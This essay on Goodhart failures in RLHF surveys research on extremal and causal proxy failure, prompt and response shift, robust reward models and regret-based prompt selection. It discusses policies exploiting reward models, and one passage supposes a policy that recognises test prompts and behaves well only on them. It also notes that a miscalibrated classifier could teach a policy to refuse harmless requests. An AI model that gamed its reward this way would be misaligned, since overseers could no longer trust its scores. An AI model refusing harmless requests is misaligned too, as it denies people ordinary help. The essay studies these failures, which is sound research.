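An extremal failure occurs when optimisation produces responses so unusual that the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that works only over the observed range. Suppose the gold reward of an explanation with s worked examples is s − s²/10, and every explanation in the comparison data has one or two. Their gold rewards are 0.9 and 1.6, which the straight line 0.2 + 0.7s fits perfectly. With five examples, the gold reward peaks at 2.5, but the line gives 3.7. With ten, the gold reward is zero and the line gives 7.2. A policy trained on this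 proxy would keep adding examples well past five, even though each extra one lowers the gold reward.

The second version is a change of regime, in which a rule that is correct in one region stops applying in another. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that underestimates wind speeds beyond those it was built for. Similarly, a reward model that reads only the first 2,000 words of a response could score shorter responses accurately, but any nonsense after that point would not affect its score.

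Gao and colleagues think extremal failure is the main reason their gold reward fell. In their formulas, α sets how fast the gold reward rises with d, the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between the two slopes as regressional loss. They attribute the β term, which bends the gold curve downwards, mostly to extremal failure. If they are right, larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar responses, because β fell as reward models grew.

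This interpretation fits the results, but the experiments never varied noise and extrapolation separately, and the kind of dependence that Kwa and colleagues describe could also bend the curve. Gao and colleagues use the same interpretation to conclude that repeated retraining reduces extremal loss but not regressional loss, because the predicted gain, βd log k, does not involve α. The gain does not involve α because they assume α is constant. If developers pooled the comparisons from all rounds, the larger dataset would presumably reduce the noise as well.

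New prompts expose an extremal failure only if they lead to unusual responses. If the policy answered a hundred thousand more questions with one or two worked examples each, the straight line would still appear to fit perfectly. Asking for as many examples as possible would reveal the mistake, as would optimising the policy harder on the old prompts and having people judge the result. Heavy-tailed errors are even harder to find, because ordinary sampling rarely produces the responses where they occur.

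### Features missing from the proxy

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world where several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and the proxy covers only some of them. The optimiser can reduce the others to raise the proxy, and if it converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

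Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose, using invented starting values, that these two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total peaks at 20 when all four values reach 5. If the optimiser continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

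Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, whatever the algorithm. The first condition is, loosely, that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. There is a limit to how bad an answer to a tax question can be, so the unlimited loss is an idealisation, but utility can still rise and then fall when the loss is limited.

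Updating the proxy during optimisation can avoid the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate how much utility a unit of resources would add through each attribute. In the example, this is initially 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one at that stage. At the best point, all four values equal 0.1 and optimisation should stop. They prove that a proxy containing the most valuable attributes guarantees improvement near the current state, provided the optimiser doesn't waste resources or move too far between updates. This is a theoretical argument for repeated human feedback, and it depends on people knowing which attributes currently matter most.

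A language model's answers also have limited space, and contractors can reward only what they notice. If the contractors have no time to check facts, the reward model may give accuracy too little weight, and a policy could trade accuracy for fluency. New prompts help here only if the contractors can see what they missed before, for instance because they already know the answers to the questions.

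### Features that accompany quality without causing it

A causal failure occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the intervention can act on a common cause of the two, a link in the causal chain between them, or the proxy itself. For example, a teacher who alters grades changes the proxy directly without teaching the pupils anything.

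Suppose knowledgeable writers tend to cite sources and get their facts right. People prefer their answers for the facts, but a reward model fitted to those choices may score answers higher for the citations. A policy can then raise its score by adding citations without becoming more accurate. This doesn't necessarily lower its gold reward, but it will if the citations are false or crowd out useful text.

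Gao and colleagues define causal failure more loosely, as a generalisation of regressional failure, and expect the two to produce similar curves. Their example is a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal if the developer used best-of-n, which only selects among responses. They would count it as a regressional or extremal failure made worse by a mistaken belief about cause. PPO is closer to an intervention because it changes the process that produces the responses.

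Prompts are a good tool for finding this kind of mistake. If all the comparison prompts are factual questions, citations and accuracy may nearly always occur together, and the data can't show which one people were rewarding. Adding requests for bedtime stories separates the two. People will prefer the story without footnotes, so a reward model that ranks the footnoted one higher has made a visible error. Prompts that call for a one-word answer can expose a bias towards length in the same way. Unlike an error caused by noise, the mistake should recur on many prompts of the same type, so correcting it on a few of them might correct it on others.

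### Opponents, and overlaps between the categories

In an adversarial failure, an agent with different goals causes the score and the judgement to diverge. The agent may be an outsider who knows which proxy the developer uses. A company could have its staff click thumbs-up on every answer that mentions its products, and a reward model fitted to those clicks would then spread the advertising to other users. The agent may also be responding to an incentive the regulator created. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

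Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where a policy actively manipulates its reward model. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. They were judging GPT-3 models in 2022, and their judgement does not carry over to current systems. New prompts would not reliably expose such a policy, because if it could recognise test prompts, it could respond well to them and manipulate the score on other prompts.

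The adversarial category overlaps with all the others, because an opponent can do damage only through noise, extreme cases or causal structure. One type of cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's list requires only an agent whose incentives follow the proxy and whose optimisation produces an extremal failure, which also describes ordinary RLHF. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it concerns agents while the regressional and extremal categories concern statistics, which makes it hard to show that the categories are exclusive or complete. Omitted features can also fit more than one category. Gao and colleagues group them with extremal failure, but Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme allows a missing cause to count as noise if its effects are distributed like noise.

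A single ranking error rarely shows its cause. If a reward model prefers an answer with ten citations to a better one with two, it may have made a random error, rewarded citations in general, or extrapolated from comparison data in which no answer had more than three. A developer could test these explanations by varying the number of citations in answers of equal quality across many prompts. Random errors would favour the answer with more citations about half the time. A general preference for citations would appear even when an answer with one citation is compared with an answer with two, while a failure of extrapolation would appear only when an answer has more than three.

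## Changes in prompts and changes in responses

A test of this kind depends on which prompts and responses the developer chooses, and so does any average over a reward model's errors. Write p(x) for the distribution of prompts and π(y | x) for the policy's distribution of responses to a prompt. The reward model then meets the pair (x, y) with probability

p(x) · π(y | x).

Let e(x, y) be the proxy reward of a pair minus its gold reward. As *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) sets out, the proxy overstates the policy's gold reward by the average of e over this distribution. The comparisons constrain e only under the distribution they came from, p₀(x)π₀(y | x). To get from one average to the other, weight each pair by how much more common it has become:

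[p(x) / p₀(x)] · [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The first factor is the prompt shift and the second is the response shift. Because they multiply, two modest changes can produce a large one. Suppose requests for a one-sentence answer rise from 5% to 30% of prompts, and the policy becomes ten times as likely to answer them with a padded paragraph. These padded answers are then 60 times as common, so any error in scoring them has 60 times the weight.

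The same paper bounds the overstatement using the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coefficient for how far the policy's pairs have moved from that distribution. The bound applies only if every pair that the policy can produce could also have appeared in the training data. This condition always holds for responses because a language model gives every response a nonzero probability, but it can fail for prompts. If the comparison data could never have included a legal question, p₀(x) is zero for legal questions and the bound does not apply to them.

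The two shifts are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. If a developer adds requests for bedtime stories and leaves the policy alone, π(y | x) stays the same for every prompt, but the reward model now has to score stories. The overall distribution of responses is the sum of p(x)π(y | x) over all prompts, so changing p changes it too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares several public datasets and finds that they differ in prompt length, the length of the preferred responses and, for harmlessness data, how often people preferred the longer response. Because these differences vary together with the labelling rules, the paper does not attribute the reward models' loss of accuracy on new datasets to any single factor.

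A prompt shift can also hurt the policy when the reward model is not at fault. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), models trained on one population of user prompts lost an average of 73% of comparisons against models trained on prompts like those in the test. They lacked training on the new kind of prompt, and a more accurate reward model would not supply that training.

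### The same fault at two accuracies

Suppose a reward model always prefers the longer of two answers, and people do too, except when the prompt calls for a short one. On a test where 5% of prompts call for a short answer, the model ranks 95% of pairs correctly. On a test where 30% do, it ranks 70% correctly. The model is the same in both tests, but the second contains more of the prompts it gets wrong.

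New prompts can therefore expose a flaw without causing new errors, by giving more weight to existing errors. A tester who used only brevity prompts would measure an accuracy of zero, which would reveal the flaw but not how often users will run into it. To estimate that, the tester would have to weight the brevity prompts back down to 5%.

Training on the new prompts doesn't necessarily repair the flaw. Suppose the reward model can detect only which answer is longer. If 5% of prompts ask for brevity, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the longer answer a lead of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 points. At 30%, the lead shrinks to log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85 points, but the reward model still ranks every brevity pair the wrong way round. To rank them correctly, it has to combine the length of the answer with the wording of the prompt, so that it scores the shorter answer higher when the prompt asks for brevity.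 A large network can presumably learn this from enough examples.

### Translated prompts and translated responses

A small early experiment suggests that changes in responses do far more damage than changes in prompts, which would mean that a search for harder prompts is aimed at the smaller problem. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a single reward model, which the OpenAssistant project had built on the language model DeBERTa. The test data were human comparisons between summaries, with the text to summarise as the prompt. The team machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish in turn, and averaged the results.

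| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts cost 2 points of accuracy, and translating the responses cost 6.6. The three languages gave nearly identical results.

The last column compares the reward model's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is the preferred one. LeVine and colleagues sorted pairs into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between the two measures. For example, if a bin holds 100 pairs and the reward model is 80% confident about each but right about 70, the gap is 10 points. Translated prompts reduced the average gap a little, while translated responses widened it.

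To vary the size of the shift, the team also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Accuracy again fell more when the responses changed than when the prompts did, and even completely random prompts lowered it less than the team had expected. With moderately garbled responses, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With badly garbled ones, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration was better than on clean text. The moderate range is more worrying because a policy in training moves away from familiar responses gradually. However, the team does not claim that random word changes represent any real shift, and says it is unclear whether the original preference still holds once most of a text is nonsense.

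They then tried to detect the shifts from the scores alone, using what they call an energy score:

−log(e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂))).

The score should be higher for unfamiliar pairs. A standard measure of performance is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen shifted example higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% for both. Even when both were translated, a threshold with a true-positive rate of 95% had a false-positive rate of 60%, which is too high for most uses.

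Another weakness of the energy score is that adding a constant c(x) to both scores lowers it by c(x), and comparisons do not determine c(x). Two reward models with identical rankings could therefore differ greatly as detectors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal representation of a response instead of its score. Among the trained policy's responses, those that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model were much further from the starting policy's responses than the rest were. This method detects a shift in responses but does not directly help choose prompts.

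### Prompts that change the right answer

The translation results are the main objection to searching over prompts, but translation is an unusually mild prompt shift. It keeps the meaning of a request, so the better summary of an English text is still the better one when the text is in French, whereas an adversarial prompt can change which answer is better.

The reward model that always prefers the longer answer keeps its 95% accuracy when all the prompts are translated, because it never used the prompts, but its accuracy falls to zero when "in one sentence" is added to each of them. A reward model that remains accurate with translated prompts, or even random ones, may understand requests in several languages, or it may largely ignore the request and judge the response by itself. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, and the second would make a search over prompts more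 promising.

A better test keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt so that a different response is better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced more than 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which added context reverses the preference between two responses. Zhou and Li (2026) built a similar test in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each make a different response the best. For example, if the task is to define armed robbery, a terse, formal definition suits a request for precise legal wording, and a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

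A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. For any two responses, one prompt favours the first and another favours the second, so the model would rank exactly half of the pairs correctly. It would also choose the best of the four exactly a quarter of the time. Of the 24 reward models Zhou and Li tested, the best ranked 70% of pairs correctly and chose the best response about 49% of the time. Two models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) ranked about 55% of pairs correctly and chose the best response about 30% of the time, not far above the 50% and 25% for a model that ignored the prompt.

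So the better reward models do use the prompt, but they still misrank about three in ten pairs when the correct ranking depends on it. This error is much larger than the two points lost to translation, although the figures come from different models and tasks, and only the translation figure is a measured drop. Language models chose the better response for each prompt in the benchmark, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks. The prompts also state their requirements explicitly, which probably makes them easier than requests where users leave requirements unstated.

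*RMGAP* has no matching test with changed responses, so it can't show which shift does more damage. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) varies prompts and responses separately. It adds noise to prompts, such as typos or irrelevant details, and changes the style of responses, such as their format or language. For each pair, it compares the reward model's confidence in the preferred response before and after the change, and tests whether the average loss of confidence is larger than chance would explain. But the design assumes that the preferred response remains the better one, as it does under translation. A fair comparison would need prompts that reverse the preference alongside responses from an optimised policy, all scored by the same reward model.

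*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that reward models gave to single-word answers when a prompt was reworded and when its meaning changed. The scores hardly differed between prompts asking for "the best thing ever" and "the greatest thing ever". When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. The ranking did not simply reverse, nor should it have, because most words are a poor answer to either question.

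A reward model can also respond to a change that should make no difference. Scoring one response under two prompts, x and x′, is an unreliable check for this because, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, the difference between the scores includes c(x) − c(x′), which pairwise training leaves undetermined. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports an experiment that largely avoids this difficulty. The experimenters changed only a demographic attribute of the prompt, such as race, and used the reward model that led the pairwise ranking in *RMGAP*. Responses sampled under the white version of a prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that version than under the black one. Responses sampled under the black version also scored higher under the white version, by 0.153 points.

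An arbitrary constant could explain an advantage that all responses share, but not the gap of 0.178 between the two groups, provided that both cover the same prompts. The reward model therefore gives a response extra reward under the version of the prompt that produced it, so training would encourage the policy to tailor its answers to the demographic group.

### Correcting for new responses

Even if prompts matter more than translation suggests, response shift remains a problem, because policy training produces it in every run. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives some evidence of the harm. Reward models that were off-policy or trained on a different set of prompts scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind in PPO. The comparison groups the two kinds of mismatch together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

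If the prompts stay the same, the first factor of the weight at the start of this section equals one. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the second factor to refit the reward model to the current policy without any new labels. Each comparison involves two responses, so its weight in the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

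w = [π(y_chosen | x) / π₀(y_chosen | x)] · [π(y_rejected | x) / π₀(y_rejected | x)],

where π₀ is the policy that produced the comparisons. Their reasoning is that no reward model can match human judgement everywhere. The parameters that fit best on the initial policy's responses are then generally not the best ones for the current policy's responses, and collecting more comparisons from the initial policy won't close the gap.

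Weighting changes how much each existing comparison counts, but it adds no new judgements. If no response in the data has more than two worked examples, reweighting can't reveal that people dislike ten. The method also needs more data as the policies diverge. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight increases tenfold, keeping the same bound takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

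In their main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, refitting the reward model after every 100,000 samples. After three rounds, the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO (both averaged over three runs). On a dataset of short chatbot requests, the gain was only about three points for each of the two policies tested.

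The weights probably don't explain most of this improvement. After each round, the method also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so refitting the reward model added about one to four points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. The team also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so that a few comparisons would not dominate the fit. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the refitted reward models learned from almost the same weighted data as the original. The unflattened weights did work in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the method came close to the best policy and ordinary PPO stalled.

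### Preparing for unfamiliar tasks

Deployment can combine both shifts, since a policy may move far from its starting point on one set of prompts and then receive another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports such a case, although its proxy reward came from written grading criteria rather than a learned preference model. A policy trained on medical questions reached a peak gold score of 31.2% on HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark, around training step 240. Its gold score averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while its proxy score on the same benchmark rose to 72%. For a policy trained on science questions, the gold score on another benchmark fell by 22 points from its peak.

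One way to prepare is to train for the worst shift within some limit. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose the reward model that minimises

max over D with TV(D, D₀) ≤ ρ of E_D[−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))].

Here D₀ is the distribution of the training comparisons, and TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A rise in brevity prompts from 5% to 30% is a distance of 0.25 if nothing else changes. In practice, the algorithm moves weight onto the comparisons with the largest loss in each small batch. For a reward model that scores longer answers higher, these would be the comparisons on brevity prompts. But a comparison can also have a large loss because a contractor chose the wrong answer, and the algorithm cannot distinguish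 the two cases.

Mandal and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. At ρ = 0.2, the best setting, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9%, a difference no larger than the uncertainty across five runs. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat prompts. In a single run with detailed results, most of the reasoning gain came from one of seven subsets, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. The team says it isn't clear why robust training should help with reasoning in particular. At ρ = 0.4, average accuracy dropped to 61.0%. At ρ = 1, where all the weight in a batch can go to its worst comparison, it was 46.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

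They apply the same idea to the policy by giving more weight to prompts where its proxy reward, after the KL penalty, is low. This leaves the reward model's errors in place. It also compares scores across prompts, which is unreliable because the constant c(x) is undetermined. The gains were small and irregular. On comparisons from MT-Bench, the result was 59.9% with ordinary PPO, 61.6% at ρ = 0.1 and 59.5% at ρ = 0.2.

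If a developer already has examples of the new task but no preference labels for them, a more targeted method is available. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, fit the reward model to labelled comparisons from a source domain while training its internal representations to look the same for source and target texts. A second output, the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of representations, and the language model underneath learns to reduce that distance. Their theoretical argument is that

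target error ≤ source error + K · W₁ / 2,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other, and K limits how fast the reward can change as its input changes.

They tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model in four settings. The first three rows give accuracy and the last gives rank correlation.

| Labelled source | Target | Source labels only | With domain matching | Target labels |
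|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers | The same kind of data in Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Answers rewritten formally | Original, noisier answers | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| Ten safety comparisons | The wider safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of arguments | Whole student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

Domain matching recovered most or all of the loss from translation but little of the loss from moving to whole essays. On the essays, a simpler baseline that also trained the model to imitate preferred source responses reached a correlation of 0.562, slightly better than domain matching.

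Wu and Choudhury assume that people's preferences rest on concepts that carry over between domains. This is reasonable for translated or misspelled text, but it fails when the target prompts reverse the preference. If the source prompts all call for detail and the target prompts for brevity, a reward model that represents both kinds of prompt alike will keep scoring longer answers higher. A few labelled comparisons on brevity prompts would reveal the mistake, but unlabelled text could not.

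## What makes a prompt hard

Researchers have to find the prompts where a reward model fails before anyone can label comparisons on them. Some search automatically for hard prompts and train the policy on them. But a prompt can be hard in several ways, and a search for one kind of difficulty can miss another.

A prompt has low reward if the policy's responses to it get a low average proxy score. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) train a second language model to write prompts with low reward.

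A prompt has high regret if the policy could score much better on it than it does now:

regret(x) = max over π′ of E_{y∼π′}[r(x, y)] − E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)].

Nobody knows the best policy π′, so in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) estimate regret from several responses by the current policy. They subtract either the worst or the average proxy score from the best score.

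A prompt exposes a ranking error if the proxy reward and the gold reward rank two responses to it in opposite orders. This is a fault in the reward model, whereas low reward and high regret describe the policy. A developer can compute or estimate reward and regret from proxy scores, but needs outside evidence about the gold reward to find a ranking error.

### Four prompts, two responses each

Suppose that a policy gives two responses to each of four prompts, and the reward model assigns these invented scores:

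| Prompt | Proxy scores | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An easy factual question | 2.0 and 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2. A hard proof | −1.0 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 3. A question that calls for one word | 0.5 for the word, 3.0 for a padded reply | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 4. A request for next week's lottery numbers | −3.0 and −2.9 | −2.95 | 0.1 |

Selecting prompts by low reward picks the lottery request. Both responses admit that nobody can know the numbers, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from choosing between them. Selecting by spread, the best score minus the worst, avoids this prompt but ranks the proof and the one-word question equally. On both, the policy gives some high-scoring responses and some low-scoring ones, so training could make the high-scoring ones more common.

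The gold reward ranks the responses in the same order as the proxy on the easy question, the proof and the lottery request. The proxy makes a ranking error only on the one-word question, where the gold reward is 2.0 for the word and −1.0 for the padded reply. Neither the average nor the spread distinguishes this prompt from the other three.

Suppose the policy initially gives each response half the time, and training reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective with β = 1. A response that leads by 2.5 points then becomes e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as the other, so the policy gives it 92% of the time. This is an improvement on the proof, but on the one-word question the average gold reward falls from 0.5 to −0.77 while the average proxy reward rises from 1.75 to 2.81.

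The one-word question also stops looking hard. Its proxy regret, measured as the best score minus the average, falls from 1.25 to 0.19, so a developer would conclude that the policy has nearly mastered it. But the regret calculated from gold scores rises from 1.5 to 2.77.

### Low scores and the undetermined constant

Even without impossible requests, the average score would be a poor guide to difficulty for a reward model trained on comparisons, because comparisons leave the constant c(x) undetermined. Adding 5 to both lottery scores gives the proof the lowest average, and subtracting 10 from both scores for the easy question makes it appear the hardest of the four. Neither change affects the spreads or the ranking error.

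Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when they combined the scores of several reward models. If each model has its own constants, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which settles the constant by pulling the average score of the compared responses towards zero on every prompt. A low average score for the policy's responses would then suggest that they are worse than the ones people compared on similar prompts. It would not show that the prompt is difficult, since the compared responses may have been unusually good.

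In practice, the constants that networks learn for each prompt are not arbitrary. *Poolwise* reports that, across prompts in the HelpSteer dataset, average model scores correlated with average human ratings at between 0.40 and 0.58. It also compares selecting the top 30% of responses by raw score with selecting them after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The subtraction lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained on pairwise preferences, yet their scores still contained useful information about how helpful responses to each prompt tend to be. The networks presumably pick this up from the text.

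But the same experimenters found that human ratings in one dataset, HelpSteer2, hardly varied between prompts beyond what chance would produce. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores on the same dataset. A developer who used average reward-model scores to find hard prompts there would mostly be sorting on differences that human raters did not report.

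For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on human ratings, adding each prompt's average rating as a training target improved the selected responses by 0.12 points. The model without that target was slightly more accurate at ranking pairs of responses to the same prompt, 76.1% against 75.3%, so selecting by the usual accuracy test would have favoured the model that was worse at comparing across prompts.

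### Why a safety classifier is different

The objection about constants doesn't apply to the safety experiments of Zheng and colleagues, because their reward is the probability that a classifier assigns to a response being safe. Such classifiers learn from labels on single responses, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this training leaves no free constant in the scores. For example, if a classifier gives an unsafe response a 20% probability of being safe, its loss on that response is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Adding 3 to the log-odds would raise the probability to 83% and the loss to 1.8, so the labels determine the level of the scores.

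If the classifier is calibrated, about 20% of the responses that score 0.2 are safe. Scores can then be compared across prompts, and a low average indicates that the policy often responds unsafely. A refusal is safe on almost any prompt, so the best achievable score is almost always close to 1, and regret is roughly 1 minus the average score. The prompts with low average reward are therefore much the same as those with high regret.

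This only works if calibration concerns the safety of single responses. LeVine and colleagues measured calibration on pairs of responses, and a preference model could be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still have arbitrary constants. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies the same kind of measure to safety verdicts. It notes that existing guard models, language models that classify prompts and responses, don't directly output a probability for each class. They write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer has to derive the probability from the words the model could have written.

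Calibration is also an average over some set of prompts. A classifier could underrate answers about medicine, overrate answers about law and still be calibrated overall. A prompt generator that favours prompts with low-scoring answers would then produce more prompts about medicine, where some of the apparent failures are the classifier's mistakes. It could also produce prompts for which the classifier ranks answers in the wrong order. If someone asks how to kill garden weeds, a classifier might score a refusal above a helpful answer, and training on that prompt would teach the policy to refuse.

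### Impossible mazes

The idea of choosing training tasks by regret comes from work on simulated environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) start with an environment that has free parameters, such as a maze whose walls, goal and starting point can go anywhere. They call setting these parameters automatically to suit the agent in training "unsupervised environment design". The later work on language models uses prompts instead of mazes.

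Mazes with randomly placed walls rarely have much structure. One alternative is to train an adversary to build mazes in which the agent earns as little reward as possible. The adversary does best by walling off the goal, but then no agent can earn any reward, and the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues saw a similar outcome with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary could apply forces to its joints. When they removed the limits on those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

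The PAIRED algorithm trains a second agent in the same mazes as the first. The adversary builds the mazes, and its reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. Both agents score zero in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for building one. It gets a reward when the second agent reaches the goal and the first does not. If agents score higher for reaching the goal faster, the reward is largest for the easiest such maze, so the mazes should get harder only as the first agent improves.

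The team then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after worst-case training and 0% after training on random mazes. In another maze, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other agents never did. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large.

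### What minimax regret guarantees

Each kind of adversary corresponds to an older rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the best worst case, and Leonard Savage proposed choosing the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with two policies and two environments. Policy A earns 0 in both environments, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Under Wald's rule, A is the better choice because its worst result is 0 and B's is −1. Under Savage's rule, B is better because its largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

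They also prove that minimax regret (Savage's rule) selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. A single policy must be able to succeed in every environment where any policy can, and the gap between successes and failures must be larger than the differences among successes or among failures. Suppose successes earn 8 to 10 and failures earn 0 to 2. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 2. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 6 there, so minimax regret rules it out. Essays seldom divide clearly into successes and failures, so the theorem is of little use for most prompts.

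In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal if that goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in most training environments. In one of their experiments, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, so going to the corner is a proxy goal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the two goals lead to different behaviour in a share α of the training mazes. The average reward of a policy that always goes to the corner is then at most α below the best possible. If training stops anywhere within ε of the best average reward and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this policy.

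Minimising worst-case regret rules out a policy that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. If the policy can see which maze it is in, some policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in each maze, and at most ε on any mixture of mazes it meets later. In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had cheese elsewhere. Regret-based methods still produced mice that went to the cheese when only 1% did.

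The reasoning seems to carry over to a language policy, because the policy sees the prompt. A policy with small regret on every prompt would do well on whatever mixture of prompts users send. But the theorem assumes that training finds such a policy, and training may not converge when several models learn at once.

Sometimes no policy can have zero regret, for instance because the agent can't see everything that matters. The prompt "Explain gravity" could have this problem if half the people who send it are physicists and half are children. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can then stagnate. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary selects only environments where regret can't fall further, even if the agent could still improve in others.

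### Estimating regret from samples

The estimate Ye and colleagues use can miss the hardest prompts, because the best sampled response may be far worse than the best possible one. If the policy proves a theorem once in a hundred attempts, six samples have only a 6% chance of including a correct proof. The other 94% of the time, all six scores are low and the prompt looks as hopeless as the lottery request.

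Abdel Sadek and colleagues encountered this problem in a game where a mouse has to collect keys and open chests. They used the highest return seen so far as their estimate of the best possible return, but the mouse rarely did well by chance in the mazes that mattered. With this estimate, their most flexible adversary led to worse results than random mazes did. The same adversary worked well when they calculated the best return exactly, but nobody has such a calculation for essays.

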